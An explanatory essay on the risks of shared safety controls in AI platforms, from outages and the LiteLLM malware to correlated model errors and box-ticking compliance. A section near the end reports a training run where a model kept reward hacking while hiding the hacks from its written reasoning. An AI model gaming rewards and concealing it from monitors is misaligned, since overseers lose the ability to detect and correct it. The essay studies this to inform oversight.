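AWS restored the addresses in under three hours, but most of the disruption came afterwards. So many systems tried to catch up at once that they overloaded the services that start new servers, and full recovery took about 14 and a half hours. The outage affected Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat, among others, according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025).

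AWS ran copies of its address program in three separate locations so that the program could survive the loss of one. Copies protect against a fire or a broken machine, but these all ran the same code and had the same flaw. A platform team that runs its filter in two places is likewise protected against losing one of them, but not against a flaw in the filter itself.

Using another region didn't always help. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region couldn't query Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, with a common type of login, because Redshift looked up those users in Virginia. Customers also couldn't open support cases for almost three hours. After Google's failure in June, Google took about an hour to post its first notice because its status page was down too, according to the copy of Google's report that its customer Ventrata published. A platform team should therefore keep its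 alarms, and the switch that turns off a faulty filter, on systems that don't depend on the platform.

It also has to decide in advance what applications do when a control is down. The retailer would get only one or two harmful requests during a one-hour filter outage, but about 20 during an outage of 14 and a half hours.

When a safety control fails, a system can do something other than stop everything or let everything through. Cloudflare had a longer outage in November 2025, after a failed update to a machine-learning classifier that detects bots. It lasted about two hours and ten minutes, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). Cloudflare says that if its software can't read new data of this kind now, it keeps using the old data, and lets traffic through only if there is no old data. The retailer could also choose separately for each action. For example, while the filter is down,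 the order assistant could keep answering questions about deliveries but hold all refunds.

These choices have drawbacks. Old data lacks the newest protections, and somebody has to decide what each action should do and rehearse it. A filter that lets requests through when it fails also gives attackers a reason to make it fail.

### Malicious code

A takeover of a shared component can be harder to notice than a crash or outage, because the attacker may want the component to keep working. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway and library that lets applications call many companies' models in the same way. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the public store for Python software. These versions collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets from the machines that ran them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers probably got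 in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build pipeline to make its releases safer.

Accounts of the scale differ. LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counts 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are probably better because it runs the store. The number of victims can't be inferred from either download total, because one company's build system can download a package many times, and one of the two versions did nothing unless the application used LiteLLM's gateway component.

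Some victims may not have known that they used LiteLLM. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depend on it, and 88% of them would have accepted a malicious version. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor, a $10 billion startup that supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a breach linked to the attack.

PyPI blocked the malicious versions for everyone, and LiteLLM released a clean one on March 30. But a stolen key works until its owner replaces it. Gateways are valuable targets because they hold keys to all the model services behind them, much as a central log store holds everyone's prompts. The attack could also have lasted longer. A bug made the malware launch endless copies of itself, which FutureSearch says made it visible.

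Staged updates offer less protection against theft, because well-written malicious code causes no errors in the first group to install it. Controlling which versions teams install helps more. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. A team can avoid this with a lock file, which fixes the exact version of each package. LiteLLM's official Docker image used fixed versions, and customers who ran it were unaffected.

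PyPI also recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that refuses any package published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have stopped this attack, since the malicious versions were gone within three hours. A platform team could make it the default for every product team, but it would also delay urgent security fixes unless the team exempts them, as some update tools do automatically. If everybody waited three days, fewer early users would be able to report malware, although security researchers also scan new packages.

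### Shared blind spots

People noticed all these failures within hours. A shared filter can also have a flaw that causes no errors, such as always missing one kind of harmful request.

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers, and researchers have studied it mostly in hiring. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can leave employers worse off overall, even if it is slightly more accurate than each employer's own judgement and each has good reason to adopt it. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) worried that the same people would be rejected everywhere.

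Hedden and Raghavan argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that the second worry is mostly mistaken. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one whatever algorithms the employers use, and a candidate who narrowly misses one job is well placed for the next. The one exception they accept is when every employer hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold. A shared algorithm then excludes more people, because the number of jobs is no longer fixed.

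Content filters fall under this exception, since there is no fixed number of questions that must get an answer. Suppose each filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless questions. Someone who asks a harmless question in three applications with independent filters has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being blocked by all three. If the applications share a filter, the chance is 1 in 100.

A shared filter can protect against harmful requests better than independent filters. Suppose someone asks ten applications for instructions to make a weapon, and each filter misses 12% of such requests. If the filters are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one lets the request through (1 − 0.88¹⁰), compared with 12% if the applications share a filter. A shared filter is therefore valuable when a single success is enough to do great harm. However, anyone who finds a wording that gets past it can reuse that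 wording on every application.

Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit the damage in hiring, because an employer gains by finding good candidates the shared algorithm overlooks. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no serious risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. Competition probably helps less with safety, because a company may gain little from preventing harm to other people.

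Hedden and Raghavan consider it a more serious objection that a shared system may learn too little about the alternatives. In their simulations, people who pooled all their information settled on one option early and failed to identify the best one more often than people in separate groups did. A platform team that uses one filter everywhere has a similar problem, since it can't see what a different filter would have caught. It could let a few teams try another filter, though they might get worse protection for a while.

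A platform can also combine different methods centrally. In another of Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, a shared algorithm that averaged many independent estimates chose better candidates than separate algorithms did, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. The retailer could do this by running several filters in one gateway, though it would help less if the filters often made the same mistakes.

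### How independent is a second check?

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

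The researchers also simulated 20 employers who used language models to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews. If the employers chose independently, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer picked a model at random, about 20% got none, so buying from different suppliers doesn't guarantee different decisions.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judge which of two answers is better. They measured how much a panel of judges is worth with the same bracket as in the variance formula:

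number of independent judges = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges (3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56)). The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of smaller open-weight models.

The retailer can use these figures to estimate the value of a second filter. If two filters each miss a share p of harmful requests, the share that both miss is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 12%:

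| Correlation between the filters' misses | Harmful requests that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.4% |
| 0.07 (like a leading model and an open-weight one) | 2.2% |
| 0.56 (like the three leading models) | 7.4% |
| 1 (identical) | 12% |

A second filter could thus remove most of the misses or fewer than half. These correlations come from judging answers, so they may differ for safety filters. The table's figures also depend on both filters being equally good, whereas the open-weight judges were right only about 66% of the time.

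Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, though fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Together, the models were equivalent to about two independent judges and did no better than the best single model. Before paying for a third filter, a platform team should run it on a few hundred labelled requests and count how many harmful ones it catches that the existing filters miss.

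A check that works differently may be better than another model. A program that compares each refund with the catalogue price doesn't read the customer's message, so the wording can't affect its result. Any second check adds delay and running costs, and usually blocks some legitimate requests.

### Who decides what every application may say?

A provider that sets a default decides, in effect, what thousands of applications may say or do, and its interests can differ from those of the applications' users. The provider may face a lawsuit if a model gives somebody dangerous instructions, but hardly anyone outside will notice if it refuses 1,000 reasonable questions, so the provider has a reason to filter more strictly than users need. Suppose a charity builds an assistant for survivors of sexual assault. A filter for sexual content may stop them from describing what they need to describe. On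 Azure, the charity can loosen the filter but has to ask Microsoft for permission to turn it off.

A provider can also benefit from weaker protection. Azure's default access keys make its AI services easier to start using, while customers bear much of the loss if someone steals a key.

Customers who switch providers can't easily take their safety settings with them. Microsoft and Google define their filter levels differently, so "medium" on one has no exact equivalent on the other. A company that switches has to choose new thresholds, rewrite its policy rules and repeat its tests.

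Portable rules make this easier. The retailer could keep its own file of 500 requests, each marked "allow" or "block", and adjust any provider's filter until its decisions match the file closely enough. The retailer would have to keep the file up to date and may have to do without features that only one provider offers. A gateway such as LiteLLM also makes switching models easier, but the company then depends on the gateway.

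Product teams also need a way to appeal their platform team's decisions. A fair system would give them a decision with reasons within a few days, from someone who didn't write the rule. If 300 teams each appeal twice a year and each appeal takes three hours, the total is 1,800 hours, or roughly one full-time job. Some of this work also helps improve the rules, because 20 appeals against the same rule are good evidence that it needs to change.

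Despite these problems, the best argument for central control is that many product teams have no safety specialist. On their own, some would build good filters, but many would probably build none, just as none of the students in Bonn protected passwords without being told to. One expert team can protect all of them and fix a fault once for everyone.

Central repairs can also be much faster. Cloudflare began protecting its customers against the React flaw the week it became public. AWS, by contrast, left customers to enforce its safer metadata service, and almost three years later they had done so on few of their servers. Cloudflare's haste caused a 25-minute outage, but many of its customers might otherwise have stayed exposed for months. Two cases can't settle the question, but they suggest that fast repairs can be worth occasional outages.

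A shared control is also easier to inspect. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when all the decisions come from one algorithm. If a shared filter blocks too many harmless messages in one dialect, for example, the platform team can find the pattern in one set of logs and fix the filter for every application.

### When teams leave the platform

Safety controls in shared infrastructure don't help teams that build elsewhere. DORA warns that rigid standards can drive teams away, and security rules can also stop teams from using shared tools. For example, Pan and colleagues came across bans on outside libraries, which protect teams from attacks like the one on LiteLLM but also cut them off from any guardrail in a popular framework.

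Leaving a platform is worse for safety than switching off one control. A team that bypasses the gateway to avoid a slow filter also loses the gateway's log and spending cap. Suppose, hypothetically, that a platform's filter prevents 20% of harm, its other controls prevent another 30%, and 15 of its 100 teams find the filter too slow. If those teams can get an exception for the filter and stay, the platform still prevents 47% of harm (0.85 × 20% + 30%). If they leave, it prevents 42.5% (0.85 × 50%). The platform team should therefore make it easier to get an exception for one control than to leave the platform.

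The retailer first has to know which teams have left the platform. Surveys of "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that an employer hasn't approved, mostly ask employees about using chatbots, so they are little help in estimating how many product teams build outside the platform. The retailer can make its own estimate by comparing its model providers' bills with the gateway's log. If the providers charge for 1,000,000 requests and the gateway recorded 850,000, about 15% bypassed the gateway. This method misses models that teams run on their own machines or pay for through another account.

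The platform team can close much of this gap by storing the providers' keys only in the gateway, so that applications can't use the company's accounts without it. But then no application can reach the providers' models when the gateway is down, unless the team maintains a second gateway or emergency keys.

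## When do safety defaults turn into box-ticking?

Box-ticking means meeting a rule's visible requirement without achieving its purpose. Suppose the online retailer's gateway holds all the keys, so no team can bypass it, and the dashboard shows a content filter on all 300 applications. Some of those filters may still do almost nothing, because a team chose the weakest setting or set the filter to check only one harmless part of each prompt. In the simple model, box-ticking raises k, the share of development with the control on, but leaves e, the control's effect, low.

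It doesn't take any dishonesty. At the retailer, it could happen like this:

1. The company wants its assistants not to harm customers. That is hard to measure, so the platform team counts the applications that have a filter. At first this is a good sign of safety, because the teams that bother with a filter mostly set it up well.
2. Management turns the sign into a target of 95% by the end of the quarter.
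3. The remaining teams meet the target as cheaply as they can. Tuning a filter on real customers' questions takes two weeks, and switching it on at the weakest setting takes five minutes. Both count the same.
4. Managers see 98% on the dashboard and conclude that the assistants are safe. They may then cut back on human review or approve riskier applications.

Suppose that 60% of applications had a filter before coverage became a target, and that these filters stopped half the harm where they were on. They prevented 30% of the harm on the platform. If coverage rises to 98% but the late adopters' filters do nothing, the platform still prevents 30%. If some of the careful teams also loosen their filters, because a weak one now passes and brings fewer complaints, the average filter might stop only 20% of the harm in its application, and the platform would prevent about 20% (0.98 × 0.2). This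 is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

A default can lead to box-ticking even without a target. When 60% of teams choose a filter, the figure is some evidence of how much those teams care, but when 98% have one because the platform switched it on, it mostly reflects the platform's settings. There may also be no one responsible for the control, because the product team assumes that the platform team picked a suitable threshold and the platform team assumes that the product team has adjusted it.

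### Web policies that didn't work

A very large study of controls that were present but ineffective concerns cross-site scripting, one of the flaws that Google's safe types prevent. A Content Security Policy is a second line of defence against it. The website sends the browser a list of places it may load scripts from, and the browser should refuse to run any other script, including one that an attacker has inserted.

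Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, searched Google's index of about 106 billion pages and found Content Security Policies (CSPs) on nearly 1.7 million hosts (site addresses such as shop.example.com). Removing duplicates left 26,011 distinct policies. The researchers checked these automatically and found that an attacker could get around 94.72% of them.

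The most common reason was the setting "unsafe-inline". Many older pages have scripts written directly into them, and a strict policy stops those scripts from running. A developer can either rewrite the pages or add "unsafe-inline", which lets scripts in the page run again, including any that an attacker has injected. Of the policies meant to block injected scripts, 88% had this setting without the safeguard that would have made it harmless. That looks like step 3, though Weichselbaum and colleagues didn't ask developers about their reasons, and they suggest that some sites may have been partway through a rewrite.

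Careful developers often failed too. The researchers picked out 2,437 policies without such obvious mistakes and could still bypass 51% of them, mostly because the policy trusted a site that hosted something an attacker could misuse. The median policy trusted 12 hosts, and the researchers could bypass nearly 95% of policies that trusted that many. Of the 15 most commonly trusted domains, 14 were unsafe. To keep a policy safe, a developer would have had to keep vetting a dozen other organizations' websites, so much of the failure came from the task being too hard.

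Weichselbaum and colleagues propose having developers mark their own scripts, which is easier than judging other people's websites. The site puts a random one-time code in its policy and on each of its scripts, and the browser runs only scripts that carry the code, which an attacker can't guess.

The study also includes an example of a control that few of its users can have chosen. About 1 million of the hosts belonged to five e-commerce platforms, which used only a few distinct policies between them. More than 600,000 of these were shops on Alibaba. Of all hosts with a policy, 99.34% got no protection from it against injected scripts, so at most about 11,000 were protected. Even if all of those were shops on the five platforms, some 989,000 other shops had a policy that didn't help, and their owners probably didn't know they had one. But Alibaba could have protected 600,000 shops by correcting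 one policy.

These figures are ten years old, and browsers have since dropped Flash, which was one way to bypass a policy. A weak policy matters only if the site has a scripting flaw, and some policies had other purposes, such as stopping other sites from embedding a page. Still, counting policies would have greatly overstated how many sites were protected.

### The surgical checklist in Ontario

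In 2009, the World Health Organization introduced a 19-point checklist for surgical teams. In the first results, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after hospitals introduced the checklist, and complications fell from 11% to 7%. Hospitals around the world adopted it, and Ontario, Canada, pushed all its hospitals to do so.

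*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each hospital adopted the checklist with three months afterwards. The 101 hospitals performed 109,341 operations in the first period and 106,370 in the second, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Surgical safety checklists may not improve patient outcomes after all*. NEJM Journal Watch reports a death rate of 0.71% before the checklist and no significant difference after it. The complication rate was 3.86% before and 3.82% after.

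The study was large enough to rule out a big benefit. With this many operations, chance alone would rarely move the death rate by more than about 0.07 percentage points, or a tenth of its starting value, so a fall of nearly half, as in the first study, would have been obvious. But the study could easily have missed a fall of 5%, which would still be worthwhile across a whole province.

Box-ticking is one explanation. Hospitals probably used the surgical checklist less fully than they reported, as the title of The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* suggests. A nurse can tick all 19 points after the operation, or a surgeon can read them aloud to a team that isn't listening.

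There are other explanations, though. Ontario's death rate was already half that of the hospitals in the first study, so there was less to gain. Three months may be too short for a team to change its habits. The checklist may also have contributed less to the first study's results than it appeared to. Patient Safety Solutions notes that the hospitals in that study improved even though they didn't follow every item, and describes a debate about whether the checklist or a change in culture was responsible. If staff at those hospitals began to speak up when something looked wrong, the checklist was partly a sign of that change, and requiring it in Ontario would not necessarily have changed how staff behaved.

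A platform team that copies a successful team's practices takes the same risk. Suppose the retailer's payments team holds a 30-minute safety review before each release and has very few incidents. If the platform team then requires a review form from everyone, it may get 300 forms without the arguments that made the meetings useful.

### Hiring audits that few employers published

A rule can also fail because people decide for themselves whether it applies to them. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, publish the results and put a notice with their job advertisements. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 0.75, below the usual warning level of 0.80.

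For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

Those percentages aren't compliance rates, because the law gives employers a lot of discretion to decide whether their system is in scope. An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, may have no such tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, and a job applicant can't tell which. Even published audits may not help much, since Consumer Reports' *New Research* concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use them.

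DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective" in December 2025, partly because its compliance reviews were inaccurate. According to AI Audits USA, the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same group.

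An AI platform has the same weakness if teams classify their own applications. If the retailer requires safety tests only for "customer-facing" assistants, a team can call its assistant an internal tool because an employee pastes the answers into the customer chat. The dashboard will then show that 100% of customer-facing assistants passed their tests. A safer platform would work out the category from facts it already has, such as whether the application can send messages or payments to customers.

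### Certificates from compliance software

Companies also buy software that collects evidence of their security practices and prepares it for an auditor. This software can save weeks of copying screenshots, but it also makes step 3 much easier.

In March 2026, the anonymous writer Deepdelver (2026) accused one seller, the startup Delve, of faking this work and falsely convincing hundreds of customers that they complied with security rules. The Tech (2026), a student newspaper at MIT, quotes the accusation that Delve was fast because it skipped major requirements. Delve's founders deny this and call the reports a "coordinated smear campaign" based on invented claims and data taken out of context. But one of them admitted that the startup "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP. Delve said it would remove substandard audit firms from its network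 and offer customers free new audits.

Some of the disputed evidence is of a kind that an AI platform would also produce. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that the leaked audit reports allegedly used identical wording to describe how well a security procedure worked. Delve replied that overlap is normal when customers adopt the same standard controls. That is reasonable in general, since reports on 300 applications that share one gateway should describe it in the same words. But the evidence that the control works in each application should differ, because it comes from different logs, test results and dates. Identical evidence would therefore need an explanation.

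Delve also said that its templates were "starting points only" and that customers were responsible for reviewing and finalizing them. A customer who bought the software to avoid that work may have assumed that Delve was responsible for it. Whether or not the accusations are true, such an arrangement can easily leave no one responsible for a control.

### How a penalty made a model's shortcuts harder to see

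An AI model in training, like a person given a target, can score well without doing the task properly. This is called reward hacking. For example, a model might write a program that recognizes the test and prints the expected answer. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the shortcut often appears in that reasoning, which gives developers a useful warning sign.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of the run:

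| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of answers that suggest reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who watched only the first row would have thought the problem was more than half solved.

The last two rows allow a rough estimate of how the numbers of silent and mentioned hacks changed. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, 11 silent and 89 mentioned in the reasoning. If the number of hacks grew by 26%, there were 126 at the end, 46 silent and 80 mentioned. The hacks that a reader of the reasoning could have noticed fell by about 10%, and the silent ones quadrupled. The 26% only approximates the growth in the number of hacks.

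Training strengthens whatever earns a better score. The model could avoid the penalty by not taking the shortcut, or by taking it without mentioning it in its reasoning. The second way kept the reward for a good grade. Penalizing the written reasoning directly made it look cleaner, but also made clean reasoning weak evidence that the answer avoided the shortcut.

The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, so the penalty probably caused the fall in the first run. The passage gives no such comparison for the 26% rise in shortcuts, which might have happened without the penalty.

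Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers could lose this kind of evidence, and advised them to consider how their training decisions affect it. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

A company can make the same mistake with its staff. If the retailer cuts a team's bonus for each incident the team reports, the team can protect its bonus by preventing incidents or by not reporting them, and not reporting them is easier. The platform team would do better to treat reports and requests for exceptions as information, and to penalize teams, if at all, only for hiding incidents.

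### Where a checklist is enough

Checklists and minimum rules can still be useful. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* describes how a doctor, Pronovost, used a checklist to prevent infections from catheters, the tubes that carry drugs into a patient's vein. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, a drop of about 80%.

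The steps themselves may partly explain the difference from Ontario. Washing hands and cleaning the patient's skin kill germs even if the doctor doesn't take the checklist seriously, but a discussion of what could go wrong helps only if people think about it. Checklists work best where the step itself prevents the harm and the main problem is that people forget to do it.

Forgetting is a problem in software too, as the Bonn password experiments showed. A requirement that produces some half-hearted attempts can still be better than none.

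The retailer can sort its own requirements by how easily a team could meet them without any benefit:

| Requirement | How a team could meet it emptily |
|---|---|
| The platform caps the total refunds an assistant can make in a day | Hardly possible, if the platform team sets a sensible cap |
| Agent-written code runs without access to customer data | Hardly possible, if the isolation is sound |
| A content filter is on | Choose the weakest setting |
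| An employee approves refunds above €100 | Approve every request without reading it |
| The application passes its safety tests | Write easy tests, or repeat a test until it passes |
| A risk assessment is on file | Copy another team's |

Coverage is a fairly good measure for the first two rows. If 98% of assistants have a working cap, about 98% have the protection. For the other rows, a coverage figure, such as the 85% Microsoft reported for its build templates, needs a second measure.

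### Which remedies help?

The most direct remedy is to measure harm as well as how widely a default is used. Ontario had hospital records of deaths and complications, so researchers could find out that the checklist had little effect on either. If the province had only had the hospitals' reports of their own compliance, it would probably have declared the checklist a success.

Few AI teams have 200,000 operations to compare. Suppose the retailer has four serious incidents in one year, adds a filter, and has two the next year. Even if the filter did nothing and the true rate was still four a year, there would be a 24% chance of seeing two or fewer. The retailer can learn more from smaller, more frequent problems, such as refunds that the accounts team has to reverse. The accounts team also has no reason to make the assistant look good, which matters because incident counts become unreliable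 when the people who report them are judged by them.

Planting faults gives an answer sooner. Weichselbaum and colleagues did something close to this when they tried to get around each policy instead of just checking whether it existed. The retailer could send each application 20 harmful requests a month through the same route as customers' messages, using copies of the tools that can't move real money. A filter that catches 88% of them will stop about 18, and one that catches 20% will stop about four, so 20 requests are enough to tell the two apart. For 300 applications, that is 6,000 requests a month, which is few compared with the million that customers send.

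Planted faults can test people too. Employee 88 approved the €400 refund for a single lamp, and nobody knows how many other mistakes the approvers miss. The platform team could add ten wrong refunds a month to the approvers' queue, block any approved ones before the money is sent, and count how many are rejected. It should tell employees about the test beforehand and use the results to improve the approval screen. If the approvers let nine of the ten through, the approval step takes time and prevents very few mistakes.

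Planted faults can also become a target. If the same 20 requests arrive every month, a team can block those and nothing else, so the platform team has to write new ones and keep them private. Even then, the requests test only for the kinds of failure that somebody has thought of.

Reviewing exceptions shows where a rule has stopped working. When 88% of policies contain a setting that cancels their purpose, asking developers to try harder is unlikely to help. The platform team should find out what the rule breaks and offer an easier way to comply, as Weichselbaum and colleagues did with one-time codes. A complete lack of exceptions can also be a bad sign, because teams may have decided that the rule doesn't apply to them, as New York's employers can. A review should therefore check a few applications that supposedly don't need the control to see whether that is true.

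Naming an owner for each control is easy, but it can also become box-ticking. A named owner doesn't help if that person has left or can't change the setting. Each control needs an owner who has the authority to change it and who has to show when it last caught a planted fault. For a default filter, someone on the platform team can own the filter, and someone on each product team can own the threshold for its application. If that split isn't written down, each can reasonably believe that the other is looking after both. There seems to be no good study of how much named owners reduce harm in software, so this advice rests mostly on common sense.

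Outside evaluators have less reason to accept a dashboard just because it looks good. In New York, the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies as the city and found many more possible violations. Anthropic found its fourth test incident only while gathering transcripts for METR.

Both of those reviewers got internal material. The students in New York could see only what employers had published, so they couldn't tell a violation from an exemption. An evaluator of the retailer's platform would need the logs, the list of exceptions and permission to plant faults, which would expose customers' data and the platform's weak points. The retailer would have to vet the evaluator and limit who can read the most sensitive records.

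Independence also depends on who chooses and pays the evaluator. Delve promised to remove substandard audit firms from its own network. An auditor that gets most of its work through the company whose customers it certifies has a reason to pass those customers quickly. The retailer's board, rather than the platform team, could hire the evaluator, pay the same fee whatever the result, and let the evaluator pick which applications to test.
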